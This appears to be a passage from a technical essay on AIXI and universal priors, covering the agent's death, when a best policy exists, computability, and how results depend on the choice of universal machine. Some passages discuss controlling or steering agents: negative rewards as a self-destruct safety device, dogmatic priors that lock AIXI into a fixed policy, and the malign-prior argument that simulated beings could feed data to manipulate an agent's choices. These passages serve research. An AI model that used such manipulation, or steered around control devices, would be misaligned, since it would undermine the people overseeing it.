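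We could also divide the missing probability among the predicted percepts in proportion to their probabilities, as Solomonoff proposed. The perilous environment then gives a reward of 2 forever, for a total of 2. At the other extreme, an early definition of AIXI's value counts only histories that never end. Always choosing action 2 has no chance of producing such a history, so its value is 0.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
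|---|---|---|
| Count only endless histories | 1 | 0 |
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Divide it among the predicted percepts | 1 | 2 |

The early definition is hard to defend. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a tiny reward and lets it continue forever without further rewards. An agent using the early definition chooses the tiny reward.

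Choosing among the other three is harder. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest we might look for a philosophically justified way to redistribute the missing probability.

### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Normally, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change an agent's choices. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that it can change them when the agent may die. On the death reading, a history that ends has the same value as one that continues with a reward of 0 in every later cycle, and the constant is not added to these zeros.

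An agent that knows its environment will provably avoid certain death if no reward is negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent will choose certain death whenever it can.

The same effect occurs in the perilous environment, where death is uncertain. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes action 1 pay −2 and action 2 pay −1. On the death reading, always choosing action 1 is then worth −2 and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, which reverses the ranking. On the ignorance reading, the value of the worst continuation also falls by 3, so the two values become −2 and −5/3, each 3 less than before, and the ranking stays the same.

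Martin and colleagues also study what AIXI learns about its own risk of death. Suppose it takes action 2 ten times and survives. These percepts have probability 1/1,024 in the perilous environment, which is the true one, and probability 1 in an environment that pays the same rewards but never stops. The odds therefore shift toward the safe environment by a factor of 1,024. Death would be evidence for the perilous one, but the agent can't learn from it. As long as AIXI survives, the probability of death it assigns to the actions it takes approaches zero, however dangerous they are. But if it always avoids a cliff, it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

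Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

### When a best policy exists

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the sets of actions and percepts are finite and utility is continuous. Utility is continuous if, for any endless history, the utilities still possible after its first n cycles all approach the utility of that history as n grows, which means the distant future makes very little difference. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition.

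The proof relies on there being only finitely many choices at each stage:

1. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest value that policies can reach or approach.
2. Infinitely many of them share a first action, because there are only finitely many first actions. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first percept, and so on for every later cycle.
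3. Combine these shared choices into one policy. For every n, some policies in the sequence agree with it for n cycles and have values as close as we like to the limit.
4. When utility is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts, differences after cycle n can change utility by at most some amount $d_n$, which shrinks to zero. The combined policy therefore has exactly the limiting value.

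Without continuity, there may be no best policy even if utility is bounded. In Wyeth and Hutter's counterexample, an agent can wait or act. If it first acts in cycle t, it gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Acting in cycle 10 is worth 0.9 and acting in cycle 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Utility is discontinuous at this endless wait because, however long the agent has waited, it can still act and get nearly 1.

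Discounting restores a best policy. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by $0.97^t$, the agent should act in cycle 6, where the discounted reward is highest, at about 0.694. But discounting does this by making later rewards count for less, which is a substantive value judgement.

An agent that doesn't discount can still do well if it can commit in advance to acting on a particular date. Acting in cycle 1,000 gives a reward of 0.999, and no policy can beat that by more than 0.001. If the agent instead acts with a probability of 1 per cent in each cycle, it is certain to act eventually and its expected reward is about 0.95. A smaller probability would give a higher expected reward. But an agent that reconsiders in every cycle and always takes the option that looks better will never act.

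### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss several puzzles of this kind. In the best known, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve decide whether to take each one. She can eat every piece she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her better off, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and God expels her.

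Suppose the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion subtracts 10. Taking the first $n$ pieces is worth $1-2^{-n}$, while taking them all is worth $1-10=-9$. Utility is bounded here, as in the waiting example, but discontinuous at the history in which Eve takes everything.

If Eve can bind herself, that is, fix all her choices in advance, she can decide to take a large finite number of pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Dutch book arguments try to show that an agent is irrational because it would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that these arguments have no force in infinite cases, and they take this as evidence that reasonable utility functions may be unbounded.

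The same defence would apply to Lin and her St Petersburg tickets. She loses \$50 for certain only because she can't commit, before she leaves home, to trade on the doorstep. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it. Even if the defence succeeds, it only shows that Eve isn't irrational, but an agent that can't bind itself still needs a policy that doesn't end in expulsion.

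### Why the theorem doesn't cover unbounded utility

With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, some endless history would leave arbitrarily high utilities possible after every finite beginning, and continuity rules this out. The same reasoning shows that utility must have a lower limit. This is also the argument that showed computable utilities are bounded in de Blanc's model.

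Wyeth and Hutter allow many more goals than a discounted sum of rewards, but their existence theorem does not cover unbounded utility. In the earlier example, utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever appears. This utility is unbounded, and it is discontinuous at the history that contains only 1s. An agent that chooses the digits does better to stop after n + 1 ones than after n, but it gets nothing if it never stops. As in the cake problem with utility $\sqrt c$, no policy is even nearly best.

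With infinitely many possible percepts, a continuous utility can be unbounded. The size of the first reward is an example, if a reward can be any whole number. But the proof of existence no longer works, and by de Blanc's theorem the expected utility diverges under a universal prior. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best action even when utility is bounded. Suppose an agent names any positive whole number n in the first cycle and gets 1 − 1/n for it, and nothing after that cycle affects its utility. It has no best action, because a larger n always gives more.

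A best policy may still exist for a particular unbounded utility, for example if the agent's actions make no difference. Wyeth and Hutter plan to study larger classes of utility functions, which they expect to be harder to compute.

### Approaching the best value from below

Wyeth and Hutter prove that when utility is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, the highest Choquet value any policy can achieve is also lower semicomputable. A program can evaluate policies over the first n cycles, increasing n as it finds more of the probability of each history. It values the probability it hasn't yet found at the level of the worst continuation, so each discovery can only raise the estimate. The highest estimate so far approaches the best value from below.

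Negative rewards can break this on the death reading, where missing probability has a utility of 0. Suppose a program has found only a probability of 0.3 for a reward of −1, so its estimate is −0.3. If it then finds another 0.1 for the same reward, the estimate falls to −0.4. The estimates approach the value from above when all rewards are zero or negative, but may move in either direction when there are rewards of both signs.

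On the ignorance reading, negative utilities cause no such difficulty if they have a known lower limit −c. We can add c to make them non-negative, approach the new value from below, and then subtract c.

The advantage mostly disappears once the agent has observed something. Updating on a history means dividing by its probability, so the estimates can rise or fall, as they do for the corrected version of Solomonoff's prior. The best value after a given history is then limit computable but often not lower semicomputable.

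### How hard it is to compute AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2017; journal version 2018), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, work out how far AIXI's choices are from being computable. They assume non-negative rewards, discount weights with a finite sum, and finitely many actions and percepts. In the table below, "one step above limit computability" means computable in the limit with access to solutions to the halting problem, and ε is any fixed positive margin.

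| Agent | A best policy | A policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | At most one step above limit computable, and never computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with the early definition of value | At most two steps above, and not limit computable on some universal machines | At most one step above, and not limit computable on some universal machines |

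Leike and Hutter say in summary that AIXI is not limit computable. With the current definition of value, they prove that best policies are not limit computable only for one specially constructed environment. For AIXI itself, they prove the weaker result that a best policy is not computable.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy, and 1 in every cycle after it first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight w. If AIXI follows its policy there, it gets 0 forever and gradually learns to expect very little reward. But the environment predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below w. The expected value of deviating therefore stays at w or above, and AIXI would eventually deviate from its own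 policy, which is impossible.

AIXI is therefore harder to compute than the environments it considers, and its prior leaves out worlds that contain agents like itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) favour a variant called reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", which puts the agent and its environments at the same level of computability. At least one such oracle can be computed in the limit, so a randomised program can approximate reflective AIXI, with choices that improve the longer it runs.

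### Knowing the values without knowing the best act

Ties can make a best policy harder to compute than the values of the available actions. Suppose a program's estimate for action A at stage k is $0.6+(-1)^k/k$, while its estimate for action B is always 0.6. Both estimates approach the correct value of 0.6. But A looks better at even stages and B at odd ones, so a program that always recommends the current leader never stops switching. Either action would be equally good, but the program can't establish that the two values are equal. If they were even slightly different, the recommendation would eventually stop changing.

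We can solve this by accepting a small loss. A program can keep its current recommendation until the estimate for another action leads by more than ε/2. Once all the estimates are accurate enough, it stops switching, and the action it settles on is within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter use a similar method, rounding the estimates to a grid, to show that near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable. The margin can shrink over time, as long as it does so at a computable rate. However, this is still only a limit computation, so an agent with a deadline may act on a bad estimate.

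Choosing a policy is sometimes easier than evaluating one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes two worlds that differ only in a hidden bit, which an agent can reveal or leave hidden. Suppose an objective ranks revealing the bit above never revealing it, and doesn't penalise delay. For any program, we can construct a policy that runs the program and reveals the bit only after the program halts. If we could compute this policy's value accurately enough, we could tell whether the program ever halts. No algorithm can do that for every program, so no algorithm can evaluate every computable policy to whatever accuracy we request. But an agent with this objective doesn't need such an algorithm, because it can reveal the bit at the start.

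## How much depends on the choice of universal machine

Every weight of the form $2^{-K}$ depends on a universal machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The choice can usually be ignored in the long run when the weights are used for prediction, but not when they are used to add up value, because changing the machine may change which of two acts comes out better.

### The invariance theorem

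Let $K_U(x)$ be the complexity of x on a universal machine U. Let $K_U(V)$ be the length of the shortest interpreter that lets U run programs written for another universal machine V. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for U, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+K_U(V)$$

and the same is true with U and V swapped. This is the invariance theorem. The two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, whatever x is.

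That constant can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary machine. He then defines a strange machine that outputs this string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of its input as the ordinary machine would. The strange machine is universal because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added to the front, but it gives the random string a weight of more than 1/2.

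### Why prediction can tolerate the constant

Suppose an agent uses a universal prior to predict a computable sequence. Its error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors add up over all time to at most 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program is 1,000 bits longer on another universal machine, the limit rises by about 347. That allows about 1,390 more steps, over the whole infinite sequence, at which the agent gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less.

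The guarantee does little to constrain short-run predictions. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers someone who has seen ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, an endless row of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine, ten zeros followed by ones has the shorter program, so the prior may favour a 1 as the next symbol. More data will eventually bring the two priors' predictions together, but that doesn't help anyone decide which prior to trust now.

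A weighted total of value doesn't even have this long-run guarantee. No observation bears on how much a person's welfare should count, so if one machine gives someone $2^{1000}$ times as much weight as another does, the difference is permanent. Evidence also can't correct the relative weights of hypotheses that predict the same observations, such as two about galaxies that nobody will ever see. If those galaxies matter, the choice of machine can affect expected utility forever.

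### A choice that flips

Suppose Ann has a weight of $2^{-10}$ and Ben has a weight of $2^{-12}$ on machine U. Someone can give one unit of happiness to either of them. Ann counts four times as much as Ben, so she should get it. Machine V needs 5 more bits than U to describe Ann, but the same number as U to describe Ben. Ann's weight on V is $2^{-15}$, so Ben counts eight times as much as Ann and should get it instead.

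The two machines can give different rankings even when the benefits are unequal. If Ben would gain three times as much as Ann, helping Ann still ranks higher under U, while helping Ben still ranks higher under V. The rankings match only if Ben's benefit is more than four times Ann's, or Ann's is more than eight times Ben's.

In general, moving from U to V can lengthen Ann's description by at most $K_V(U)$ bits and shorten Ben's by at most $K_U(V)$ bits. The invariance theorem therefore guarantees that Ann still has more weight only if her lead on U is greater than

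$$K_U(V)+K_V(U)$$

bits. With two interpreters of 100 bits each, her lead has to exceed 200 bits, which means that she must count more than $10^{60}$ times as much as Ben. The same limit applies to acts that affect many people. If an act's weighted gains on U exceed its weighted losses by a factor of more than $2^{200}$, it is also an improvement on V.

When benefits and losses are bounded, the only comparisons that hold on every universal machine are those where somebody gains and nobody loses, which strong Pareto already settles. Suppose an act makes Ben worse off and gives a benefit of limited size to everyone else. We can adapt Müller's strange machine so that it outputs Ben's address when it reads a 0, and runs ordinary programs only after reading a long row of 1s. Ben then has at least half a unit of weight and everyone else together has almost none, so the act counts as doing more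 harm than good. The same method can make any act that benefits somebody count as an improvement.

Ord accepted only the claims about hyperreal totals that hold on every ultrafilter, which left him with the overtaking criterion. Accepting only the claims that hold on every universal machine leaves much less.

### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

An agent that learns by acting may never recover from a bad choice of machine, even when evidence could in principle correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitably chosen machine can make AIXI keep to almost any policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

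Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and any universal prior ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Now mix the two in the proportions

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The mixture is still a universal prior, because it gives every hypothesis in ξ a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

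With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that any deviation leads to a permanent reward of 0. It can't learn otherwise by following π, because ν and ξ make the same predictions while it does. If 1 stands for the highest reward still available, deviating is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as ξ predicts that π will earn more than 0.01, and may deviate otherwise.

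For example, suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI settle for a third of the rewards, although guessing at random would earn half. An agent that cares only about the next reward does not have this problem, because no later punishment can deter it.

Another construction makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares about only the first m cycles. The machine reads m random bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so the first m percepts don't depend on what the agent does. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable, resource-limited version of AIXI, from taking any action.

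These results also undermine two claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. One is that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate π.

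The other claim concerns a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, an agent's expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses the same universal machine as AIXI. But AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the test uses a different machine. AIXI with its original prior can also score badly, if the test's machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that forever punishes an agent for taking AIXI's first action and rewards it for taking any other. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

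Extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero whatever machine it uses. However, BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every policy does equally badly. Exploration can only correct beliefs about the environment, so it can't settle whether Ann or Ben matters more.

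A universal prior might also mislead an agent even if the machine was chosen well. Christiano argued that some short programs simulate simple worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains, these beings may have preferences about our world and an incentive to influence anyone who bases decisions on the prior. They could make their world produce the data we have seen so far, followed by whatever would lead us to act as they wish. The main reply is that if a sound prior gives this possibility a high probability, we should take it seriously as a fact about our situation rather than treat it as an attack on our reasoning. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to accept this reply but has partly changed his mind.

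### The search for a natural machine

The troublesome machines can seem contrived. Finney hoped that one machine would turn out to be the obvious "unit UTM", with all others as variants of it, though he admitted that this seemed unlikely. *Law without law* fixes an arbitrary machine, because any two give probabilities within a constant factor of each other.

We could require that a machine and some reference machine each have a short interpreter on the other. This rules out Müller's strange machine, whose interpreter has to contain a million random bits. But Leike and Hutter point out that it only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. It also doesn't rule out every dogmatic prior. When ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The length of the dogmatic machine's interpreter on the reference machine depends mainly on the policy,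 so it can be short for a simple policy like doing nothing.

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He noticed that the strange machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one. This suggests a random walk over machines. Each step feeds the current machine one random bit and moves to the machine that does whatever the current one would then do with the remaining input. The walk avoids any bit that leads to a machine that isn't universal. If the share of time spent at each machine settled down in the long run, we could use those shares as weights to average the machines' algorithmic probabilities. Unnatural machines would count for little, because the walk would rarely reach them.

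Unfortunately, the walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ that behave rather like a computer virus. Machine $M_i$ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The probability that a walk starting at $M_1$ stays on this path forever is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx0.289$$

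Since the walk has a positive probability of never coming back, no machine gets a positive long-run share.

The method works for some smaller collections of machines, such as one in which a particular string of bits always resets a machine to a fixed universal one, but somebody has to choose the string and the fixed machine. Müller also proves that if a collection works, we can relabel all its outputs by any computable one-to-one rule and get another that works equally well but assigns the probabilities to different strings. He compares this to choosing whether to list the particles' positions or velocities first when describing a box of gas. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail.

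This argument is convincing against any method that treats all labellings alike. If such a method gave one string a positive probability, it would have to give infinitely many others the same probability, and the total would be infinite. Someone could still argue for one labelling on other grounds, such as physics, but that would be a claim about the world rather than a result in the theory of computation.

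### Why no computable prior is universal

A computable prior would at least let people see what they were choosing. But Hutter proves that no computable prior can do what a universal prior is meant to do. A prior *dominates* a hypothesis if it gives all possible data at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives them, which is why a universal prior's predictions converge. His results depend on how well a program can calculate the prior:

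| The prior is | Can it dominate every computable distribution? | Every lower semicomputable semimeasure? | Every limit-computable distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable to any accuracy | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit computable | Yes | Yes | No |

The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures has a member that dominates all the others, while the classes of computable and limit-computable distributions have no such member.

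The proof for computable priors is easiest to see with distributions over whole numbers. Let P be any computable prior, and divide the numbers into blocks: 1, then 2 to 3, then 4 to 7, and so on. Block n contains $2^{n-1}$ numbers, so the least probable number in it has a probability of at most $1/2^{n-1}$ under P. Let Q give that number a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) and the rest of the block zero. Q is computable and its probabilities total 1. In block 20, Q gives its chosen number a probability of 1/420, more than 1,200 times the most P can give it, 1/524,288. The ratio grows without limit in later blocks, so P doesn't dominate Q.

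Neth builds a dilemma on a similar argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior over sequences of bits, we can write a program that always outputs a next bit the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The prior never learns to predict this sequence, and it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. For example, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives zero probability to an endless row of zeros.

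Critics object that universal priors are arbitrary and uncomputable. Defenders usually reply that the priors converge as data come in, and that we can approximate them. Neth argues that they can't give both replies. Each computable approximation rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations that rule out different sequences need not converge. They may even come to disagree as strongly as possible on the same evidence. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would build in assumptions about the world that a universal prior was supposed to avoid.

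One possible answer is that an agent's real prior is the uncomputable one, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. Giving the approximation more computing time at every step doesn't help either. If it must output each prediction before the next bit arrives, the procedure is still a program, and Putnam's construction still applies to it.

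An ethical total may not need a universal prior, because it doesn't have to predict anything. We could instead give position n a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights are positive, sum to 1 and are easy to compute. All positions after N together weigh 1/(N + 1), so an agent can calculate where to stop. But these weights don't depend on description length, and someone has to justify this particular rate of decline.

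### The machine as part of one's values

If nothing singles out a machine, we could treat the choice as a matter of values. This fits Dai's suggestion that the weights measure how much we care about each outcome. A person's machine would then be like a discount rate. Two people who disagree about Ann and Ben would have different priorities, and neither would have made a mistake. A similar position about beliefs is already well established. Neth notes that subjective Bayesians think a prior expresses personal opinions, so they don't expect everyone to end up agreeing.

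This makes the view consistent, but it weakens the claim that weighting people by description length is impartial. That claim relied on the rule not referring to anyone in particular, but the choice of machine can still favor particular people. An egoist can weight everybody by algorithmic probability and still get at least half of all the weight, by choosing a machine that outputs their own address when it reads a 0. A nationalist can follow the same rule and choose a machine that gives compatriots short addresses.

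Excluding such machines requires a strict standard for which ones are acceptable. Even if two machines can each emulate the other with an interpreter only 20 bits long, the relative importance of two people can differ from one machine to the other by a factor of up to $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. The equally weighted average of two machines' algorithmic probabilities equals the algorithmic probability on a third machine, which simulates one of the two depending on the first bit of its program. Averaging over more machines still requires choosing a weight for each.

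People could also agree on a machine before any of them knew which address they had. Nobody could then rig the choice in their own favour, so the procedure would be fair in the way a lottery is. But someone who thinks impartiality requires equal concern for everyone would object to the resulting weights whichever machine they chose.
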